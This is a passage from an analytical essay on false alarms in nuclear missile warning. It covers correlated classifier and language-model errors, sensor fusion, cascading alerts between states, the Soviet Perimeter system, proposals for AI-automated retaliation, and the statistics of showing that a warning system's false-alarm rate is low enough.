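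Testing may miss errors that programs share. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests might catch unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse. If engineers repeatedly corrected two missile classifiers on the same archive, both could perform very well on it but fail together on an attack unlike anything in it.

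### Language models that are wrong together

Recent measurements suggest that machine learning models also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Buying two of the best systems from different suppliers may therefore provide less protection than it appears to.

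In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) offers the most useful comparison for warning systems. It tests how often two models accept the same false claim, using the formula above. When a simple classifier read each model's internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another classifier, joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the correlation fell.

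Diversity did so little partly because each model was often wrong, so many joint errors would have occurred by chance. If each model were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, nearly all joint errors would come from correlation. The same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, would then be worthwhile, cutting joint errors by about 28%, but full independence would cut them by more than 99%.

These findings apply only partly to sensors. Kim and colleagues measured how often models chose the same wrong answer when several were possible, but a classifier that must choose between "missile" and "not a missile" has only one wrong answer. Two such classifiers always agree when both are wrong, so the relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same event.

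Language models also receive the same words as input and are trained on much of the same text. An infrared classifier and a radar classifier receive different physical measurements, so their errors should be less correlated. The findings apply more directly to two classifiers that process the same infrared images, or to two chatbots that summarise the same intelligence for a president. For infrared and radar, the findings are mainly a reason to measure how correlated the errors are before relying on their independence.

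### Fusion and dual phenomenology

Sensor fusion can weaken the requirement for separate confirmation even if nobody abolishes it. Richter and Tom argue that this could happen in China, which has built both the infrared satellites and the radars that dual phenomenology needs. Chinese military researchers have published several designs that combine a missile's characteristics from many sensors into one assessment. Some of these researchers are linked to the Korla missile test complex and wanted faster and more automated detection.

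Once a program has combined the data, officers may be unable to trace a detection to a particular type of sensor. Under time pressure, they might accept a high-confidence combined assessment instead of waiting for two separate ones. Richter and Tom also see a preference for speed in the military's praise for a research director who removed security measures that slowed command procedures. Chinese proposals for reducing false alarms are mostly technical, such as combining several scans, and seldom involve political safeguards.

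Richter and Tom acknowledge that China could fuse sensor data and still require dual phenomenology, and that they can't judge its rules with high confidence. They would think such a requirement more likely if fused results only advised officers, if separate programs assessed each type of sensor, or if Chinese leaders talked more about false alarms. They found few of these signs, but this is fairly weak evidence against a requirement, since a state would probably keep its rules for confirming an attack secret, and published research shows what engineers are studying, not how officers use it. The concern also applies to the United States, which plans to bring radar data into its new satellite ground system.

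Fusing data from several sensors can suppress noise in each one, speed up detection and keep the system working if one sensor fails. Surviving the loss of a sensor could matter early in a war, when an enemy might destroy a radar and make it impossible to confirm an attack under a strict rule that two sensors must agree.

The earlier threshold example shows both the gain and the danger. Two independent sensors each give readings around 0 for noise and around 4 for a missile, with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two rules and a third that combines them. The right-hand column assumes a fault has left one sensor stuck at 10 when there is no missile.

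| Rule for reporting a missile | Missiles detected per look | False alarms per million looks | False alarms per look with one sensor stuck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each reading above 2.6 | 84% | 20 | 0.4% |
| Sum of readings above 6.6 | 84% | 1.6 | Almost 100% |
| Sum above 6.6 and each reading above 2 | 83% | 1.5 | 2.3% |

Adding the readings cuts ordinary false alarms more than tenfold because it uses all the information in both sensors. But a broken sensor can then raise the alarm alone. Also requiring modest support from each sensor removes most of that danger and causes very few extra missed missiles. A state could therefore get most of the benefit of fusion without giving up separate confirmation, as long as the program keeps the two readings separate.

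A second type of sensor may not help much with some weapons. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less infrared light than a ballistic missile's plume, so satellites have trouble confirming a radar track of either. They think China probably wants to detect these weapons for air defence rather than to launch a nuclear counterstrike before the weapons arrive.

### Alarms that set off other alarms

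Errors can also be correlated across borders. The mathematician Linn Sennott examined simultaneous alarms in "Overlapping False Alarms: Reason for Concern?", a chapter of the Beyond War Foundation's *Breakthrough* (1988). In *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks”*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) drew partly on Sennott's work to estimate that officers take about 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm.

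Overlapping alarms are dangerous within one state because the same people may have to investigate both. The next table assumes that the time needed to resolve an alarm is exponentially distributed and that handling two at once doubles the average to seven minutes. The decision times are Barrett and colleagues' central estimates for the United States under launch on warning. The percentages are the chance that officers run out of time before resolving an alarm.

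| Apparent attack | Decision time | One alarm | Two at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land-based missiles | 20.25 minutes | 0.3% | 5.5% |
| Submarine missiles | 3.25 minutes | 40% | 63% |

Alarms in two rival states seldom overlap by chance. If they start at random at rates λ₁ and λ₂ and last y₁ and y₂ on average, the expected number of overlaps is

λ₁λ₂(y₁ + y₂).

The United States held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979. If the Soviet Union had held as many and each had lasted 3.5 minutes, a US and a Soviet conference would have overlapped by chance about once in 12 years. But if one conference in 100 on either side had caused one on the other, there would have been about 1.6 linked pairs a year, nearly 20 times the rate of chance overlaps.

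A false alarm or a fake video can start a sequence of precautions that each side correctly detects and answers with its own, so this kind of link doesn't require a sensor error in the second state. Bracken begins *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* with Europe in 1914, arguing that no single dictator or event caused the war.

The second state may also need less evidence once it is on alert, so an alarm in one state can make the next false alarm in the other more likely to pass its checks. In their main model, Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia require both satellite and radar evidence in calm periods but only one of them in a crisis. Their appendix cites Russian procedures under which a missile-attack signal can be based on radar alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria and longer tracking. If each sensor is wrong once in 1,000 events and their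 errors have a correlation of 0.1, dropping the second sensor would raise the rate of accepted false reports from about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

Let g be the average number of further alert steps that each step provokes from the other side. If g stays constant and below 1, a single false alarm leads to an average of

1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g)

steps in all, counting the first. That is two steps if g is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the expected number has no limit unless people intervene.

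Better machine learning classifiers might cut the number of initial false alarms tenfold. But they might also detect smaller changes in a rival's forces and report them sooner, which could raise g. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the total number of alert steps would still fall by half, but each chain that started would be five times as long on average, and people would have less time between steps to stop it.

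### Keeping errors separate

The simplest remedy is to show officers a separate verdict for each type of sensor before any combined score. They can then notice when the satellite reports a missile and the radar doesn't. Officers would still need a direct line to the sensor sites, in case a faulty computer altered both verdicts.

Using different training data and methods should reduce correlation further. Using different suppliers is a poor substitute if they all train on the same archive or simulator. Knight and Leveson recommended against relying on chance to produce diversity, pointing out that hardware engineers look for ways parts could fail together and change the design to prevent them. For missile warning, this could mean labelling radar tracks without reference to satellite reports, building the two classifiers' simulators separately, and testing both classifiers on the same difficult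 events.

Engineers can also find some joint errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accepted both claims, they were both wrong about the false one. A comparable test for missile warning might show two classifiers a track played forwards and backwards. If both classifiers reported a rocket climbing from its launch site each time, they would share at least one error. The method can't detect consistent mistakes, such as accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

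Keeping one channel on physical rules makes the methods very different. It can be worthwhile even if the rules are less accurate than a classifier:

| Infrared channel | Radar channel | Correlation | Joint false reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier, wrong once in 1,000 | Classifier, wrong once in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Classifier, wrong once in 1,000 | Physical rules, wrong once in 100 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
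| Classifier, wrong once in 1,000 | Physical rules, wrong once in 100 | 0.01 | 1 in 24,000 |

The rule-based radar is ten times as likely to be wrong, but the combination is better as long as the correlation stays below about 0.03. However, its rules for ballistic paths might reject a hypersonic glide vehicle, leaving a real attack unconfirmed. Designers could have the system send such disagreements to officers as unconfirmed reports, provided no part of the system treats them as harmless.

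None of these measures prevents two states from reacting to each other. Each state could refuse to count political tension, a lost sensor or its rival's alert as a substitute for the second sensor. This would keep the standard of evidence the same in a crisis, though officers would have less time to act if the attack were real. Wallace and colleagues called for the superpowers to dismantle missiles with short flight times and to communicate and coordinate much better in a crisis. Without those missiles, each side would have longer to resolve its own alarm, and better communication could let one side explain an alert before the other went on alert in response.

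## Whether the false alarm rate can be shown low enough for automatic retaliation

A machine that retaliates automatically acts on every false alarm. To be as safe as the leaders in the earlier example, who faced one false alarm a decade and acted on one in 1,000, it would need to have no more than one false alarm every 10,000 years. Its builders would also need a way to know they had achieved this.

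### The break-even rule

Suppose an alarm has sounded and the probability that it is real is p. Responding is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and costs C_FP if it is one. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, and costs C_FN. Responding has the lower expected cost when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Engineers can use the same formula to set a classifier's operating threshold, but in automatic retaliation a false alarm fires a weapon instead of adding a track to an operator's screen.

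For nuclear retaliation, C_FN is smaller than it may seem. An interceptor can destroy an incoming missile, so failing to fire one may cost many lives. Retaliation doesn't stop warheads that are already on their way. Holding back costs only what the state would have gained by striking at once instead of later, such as the use of missiles that the attack destroys in their silos. Supporters of fast retaliation would add its value as a deterrent. With some invented costs, the rule gives:

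| Response | C_FP : C_FN | Alarm must be real with probability above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptor, harmless debris if wrong | 1 : 100 | 1% |
| Interceptor, friendly aircraft if wrong | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Nuclear strike, silo missiles lost by waiting | 10 : 1 | 91% |
| Nuclear strike, submarines can retaliate later | 1,000 : 1 | 99.9% |

The probability p depends on the base rate. If a is the yearly chance of an attack, d the chance of detecting it and f the number of false alarms a year, then p = ad / (ad + f), and the rule becomes

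f < a × d × C_FN / C_FP.

If the yearly chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 and the machine detects 99% of attacks, the third row allows one false alarm in about 100,000 years, and the fourth row allows one in about 10 million years. A target of one false alarm in 10,000 years is therefore lenient. In a tense month with a 1 in 100 chance of attack, the third row would allow one false alarm in about 84 years. A state might therefore switch the machine on only in a crisis, but the state would then need to know the false alarm rate in a crisis.

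The test is also easy to pass, because the rule compares responding only with doing nothing. In 2003 Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, which makes p about 82%. The crews would pass even if shooting down an aircraft were as bad as missing a missile, yet the losses led to an official inquiry and new software. A person who can wait another minute for radar data has a better option than responding immediately or doing nothing.

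### Perimeter

The closest any state is known to have come to automated retaliation is the Soviet Perimeter system. Most of what is public comes from interviews that former Soviet officers and officials gave in the early 1990s. Horowitz and colleagues piece together the following sequence from them:

1. Someone activates the system in a crisis.
2. Light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
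3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers launch rockets that fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

In these accounts a person still makes the final decision, though a junior one whom the system has cut off from the usual chain of command. The accounts differ on how much else was automatic. Some former officials recalled that Soviet engineers studied or even developed such a system but never put it into service. They may have meant a fully automatic version, since several others confirmed that Perimeter was active. The interviews are poor evidence of what Russia operates now.

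Horowitz and colleagues, citing Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers*, explain that the purpose of Perimeter was to influence Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he were killed had less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Perimeter could serve this purpose even though the Soviet Union kept it secret from the United States, which seems pointless for a deterrent.

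Perimeter was also less exposed to false alarms than launch on warning because it responded to explosions rather than to warnings of an attack. A classifier that mistook a cloud for a missile could not have triggered it by itself. But if a terrorist's nuclear bomb had cut off communication with the General Staff during a crisis, every condition except the officers' consent might have been met.

### The proposal for an American counterpart

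In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the United States may need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave too little time for the existing system to respond to a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe this argument in *Out of the Loop* and note that very few scholars support automating nuclear use.

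The time pressure is real, but there is disagreement about the remedy. In Barrett and colleagues' model of accidental war, when Russian leaders see a missile coming from a nearby submarine, the most likely time they have to decide is effectively zero, and the longest is one minute. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams favour AI in early warning but still want a human in the loop for every use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was too easy to fool, and too likely to learn something its designers did not intend, to run nuclear operations without human control.

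*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) disputes that the United States has to respond so fast. It cites simulations in which hundreds of US silo-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. This lowers C_FN and weakens the case for any response before the warheads land.

Falcone and colleagues support a posture called "decide under attack", which the retired admiral James Winnefeld proposed. On receiving a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the alarm proved false. Submarines and land-based missiles might prepare to fire while the bombers stayed on the ground. If the president died or lost contact, the forces could still carry out the order. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could exploit this by faking an attack convincingly enough to provoke the order, then cutting communications so that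 the president could not cancel it. They expect that other means of communication would usually survive, since no real attack would have damaged them. The delay would still leave time to gather evidence that would arrive too late for a machine responding to the first alarm.

### Experiments on automated threats

A state could also automate retaliation to frighten an opponent into backing down. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be ruinous. A computer would follow its program regardless of the consequences, so handing it the decision might make the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

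Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, he explicitly threatened a nuclear response and kept the decision for himself. In the other, an AI system would launch at least one nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Members of the public read a vaguer warning and then one of these two versions, while members of parliament (MPs) read all three. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from those to the threat under Putin's control.

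| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Opposition to defying the threat | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

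The 2023 text stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later studies to make the test harder. Making a threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the 2023 study, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56% for the explicit threats. All three samples rated explicit threats as more credible than vague ones.

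The MPs put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39% whether or not a machine was in charge, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or found it easier to justify backing down from one. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) summarised the results as showing that automation made threats more credible and people more willing to back down. The first sample supports both claims, but each of the other two supports only one.

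The scenario also made the threat easier to believe than it might be in practice, because British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is software, which is hard to show to an opponent. A state that can't prove it has automated its response takes on the risk of an accident and may gain no credibility.

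Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automation and warn that it could raise the risk of nuclear use. They think the fear of accidents may deter a government from building the system, but may also make the opponent back down. A false alarm would be especially likely with the trigger in their scenario, because the machine would have to distinguish strike aircraft on a combat mission from those on patrol or in training.

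The MPs thought accidental nuclear use about as likely with automation (28%) as without it (26%). Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may trust the tests a state would run before deployment more than the public does.

### What a clean record can prove

The most direct test is to run the system and count false alarms. If they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). Any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely is implausible, so the highest plausible rate satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, or

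λ = 2.996 / n ≈ 3 / n.

| Years without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 a year |
| 10 | One in about 3 years |
| 60 | One in 20 years |
| 3,000 | One in 1,000 years |
| 30,000 | One in 10,000 years |

Showing that false alarms occur less than once in 10,000 years therefore takes 30,000 years without one. If one occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 47,000 years. The true false alarm rate may be far lower than the record can establish.

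Running many copies of a system would provide evidence faster if each met different conditions, as airliners do. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours for civil aircraft. That is about 11 times as strict as one false alarm in 10,000 years. However, 1,000 aircraft fly about 100 million hours in 30 years, the equivalent of 11,000 years of continuous operation. But a state has one national warning system, and extra copies of its software fed with the same sensor data would tend to fail together.

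Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what an observer should believe who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After t₀ years without a failure, the chance of getting through another t years is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 20 years without a false alarm has an even chance of running another 20 without one, and a 0.2% chance of running another 10,000. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with strong reasons to trust the system. In one example, a thousand hours of testing could support a claim of a million failure-free hours only if the observer already more or less believed it.

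Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center reached the same conclusion about flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a program has a one in a billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight, the first failure should take about 1.1 million years to appear, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because the common faults appear first and each later repair improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from an experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program. To reach the reliability needed, the programmers would have had to remove 23, and waiting for the last one to appear would have taken 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each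 caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single fault of that kind could push the false alarm rate above the allowed limit and still go undetected for the system's life.

Dividing the requirement between two sensors could make it easier to demonstrate, depending on how correlated their errors are. If the satellite system gives a false report once in 100 years and the radar system wrongly confirms one in 100 of those, both will be wrong together once in 10,000 years. Demonstrating each rate takes only about 300 years or trials without an error. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish that the errors are independent at such low rates, because the joint failures that would disprove it are too rare to observe.

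A proof can replace some testing. For instance, engineers might prove that a program never passes a test message to the live display, which would have prevented the alarm of November 1979. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. Nobody has a complete formal description of everything that can look like a missile.

### Updates and changed conditions

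A record without false alarms applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it may be than the old one. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that causes a false alarm once a decade. That possibility alone gives an expected rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 false alarms a year, ten times the target, even if the previous version was perfect.

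A retrained classifier needs its own record because retraining may change any of its scores. With yearly updates, no version of the US Space Force's ground system would have more than a year of service. A year without false alarms shows, by itself, only that the rate is below three a year. A good record from earlier versions would add only limited assurance. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas applies to an observer who starts with no opinion and knows that n earlier products of a method all met the requirement. It gives the next product a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) of meeting it too. After ten successes that is 92%, but nobody could know that ten warning systems had met a requirement of one false alarm in 10,000 years.

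The record also covers only the conditions in which it was collected. In 2007, according to Horowitz and colleagues, a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose their navigation and some communications as they crossed the international date line. Flights that stayed on one side of the line would not have revealed the fault, however many there were.

For a warning system the equivalent may be a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, American forces were on heightened alert for about 30 days. A month like that without a false alarm would show only that the system's false alarm rate in a crisis was below about 36 a year. If crises fill 1% of the time, and a system gives one false alarm per 20,000 years of calm but one per ten years of crisis, its overall rate is about one in 950 years, with 95% of the false alarms in crises. Decades of peacetime operation would not reveal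 the higher rate in crises.

### What tests of learned systems can measure

Supporters of learned systems can answer that nobody has to wait 30,000 years, because a computer can classify stored data much faster than the events happened. Engineers can replay an archive of tracks through each new version before putting it into service. They can run it in shadow operation, in which it receives live data but its reports are not passed on. They can also stress-test it with added noise, missing sensors or simulated raids.

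For familiar events, these methods give tight estimates. At the Space Force's rate of 6,500 potential missile events a month, two years of shadow operation would cover 156,000 events. If the classifier reported none of the harmless ones as missiles, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about one in 52,000. Replaying a million harmless events without a false alarm would lower the bound to three in a million. Engineers can repeat the replay after each update, which removes much of the objection about new versions.

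Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can help. If a system receives one input a month and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could establish the extreme reliability in their example. A missile warning system receives far more inputs, about 2.3 billion potential missile events in 30,000 years. A thousand computers could test that many in under three days, but recording that many different events would take the full 30,000 years. Replaying the same million tracks adds no information, and an error rate of three in a million would still allow a single sensor to make one false report about every four years.

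Simulated tracks could supply enough test cases, but the result would then depend on the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, and that engineers now had to trust the software that feeds in the test cases and the "oracle" that decides whether each answer is right. In missile warning, the oracle is usually an analyst's label. If one label in 100,000 is wrong, the test can't measure an error rate of one in a billion.

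The total false alarm rate is a sum over kinds of event:

λ = r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + …,

where r is how often an event of each kind occurs in a year and e is the chance that it leads to a false alarm. Here is an invented example for a complete system with two sensors.

| Kind of event | How often | Chance of a false alarm each time | Resulting false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar sensor events | 78,000 a year | 1 in 10 billion | One in 128,000 years |
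| Objects of a kind never seen before | One in 20 years | 1 in 100 | One in 2,000 years |
| False data from the system's own computers | Two a year | 1 in 10,000 | One in 5,000 years |

Together these produce one false alarm in about 1,410 years. If better training made the classifier ten times as accurate on familiar events, the total would only improve to one in about 1,430 years. Replay and shadow operation mostly measure the top row. A stress test can estimate how likely a strange object or faulty message is to cause a false alarm if the testers thought of it, but not how often such things will happen or which ones the testers missed. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software as more a way to find faults than to measure reliability, because software can fail on one odd combination of inputs that no general increase in load would produce.

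The rate of missed attacks is even harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a system detects at least 99% of attacks, it would have to detect about 300 attacks without a miss, and there have been no attacks to test it on. Falcone and colleagues add that a system that is nearly always right to report "no attack" will seem more accurate than it is, because nearly all the cases in its record are easy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which proposes safety reviews, concludes more generally that governments may no longer be able to assume they can adequately test the technology in nuclear systems.

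### Estimates of accidental war from older systems

Researchers tried to estimate the risk for threshold-based warning from the historical record. Wallace and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of a severe false alarm during a single lengthy crisis, but they did not estimate how often crises happen. If there were one every 50 years, there would be an average of one severe false alarm a century, a hundred times the target rate of one in 10,000 years.

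Barrett and colleagues built a fuller model in 2013. They followed each alarm through the chain of conferences to a decision, added nuclear terrorism as a possible cause of mistaken retaliation, and gave most inputs a range instead of a single value. Their main case assumed that leaders might launch by mistake at any time, while an alternative case assumed they might do so only during a crisis.

Some of these inputs come from data. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year by their count, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Even the number of missile display conferences, the best-recorded input, varied about sixfold over those seven years. The model treats the Soviet and Russian systems as equivalent to the American one because little public information about them is available.

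The estimated chance that leaders would launch on a convincing false alarm is close to a guess. Barrett and colleagues had one relevant case for calm periods, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. They gave the probability of a launch, p, a density of 2(1 − p), which has a mean of one in three and a 90% range from about 3% to 78%. They had no cases for crises and treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They also describe some of their terrorism inputs as "somewhat arbitrary".

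Barrett and colleagues count one alarm that reached the highest level in the 37 years to 2012, again the Norwegian rocket. Using a 90% interval, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 8 years and one in 720 years. If such an alarm happens once in 37 years and leaders launch on an average of one in three, they would launch by mistake about once in 111 years. If they launch on only one in 1,000, they would do so about once in 37,000 years. The record is not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

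Automated retaliation would set the launch probability to 1, which would remove the least certain number in the model, and every alarm that passed the system's checks would start a war. The record has one false alarm in 37 years, so the rate would have to fall about 270-fold to reach one in 10,000 years. A learned classifier might achieve that reduction for false alarms caused by clouds and satellites, but the one alarm in the record came from a real rocket that the radar had tracked correctly.
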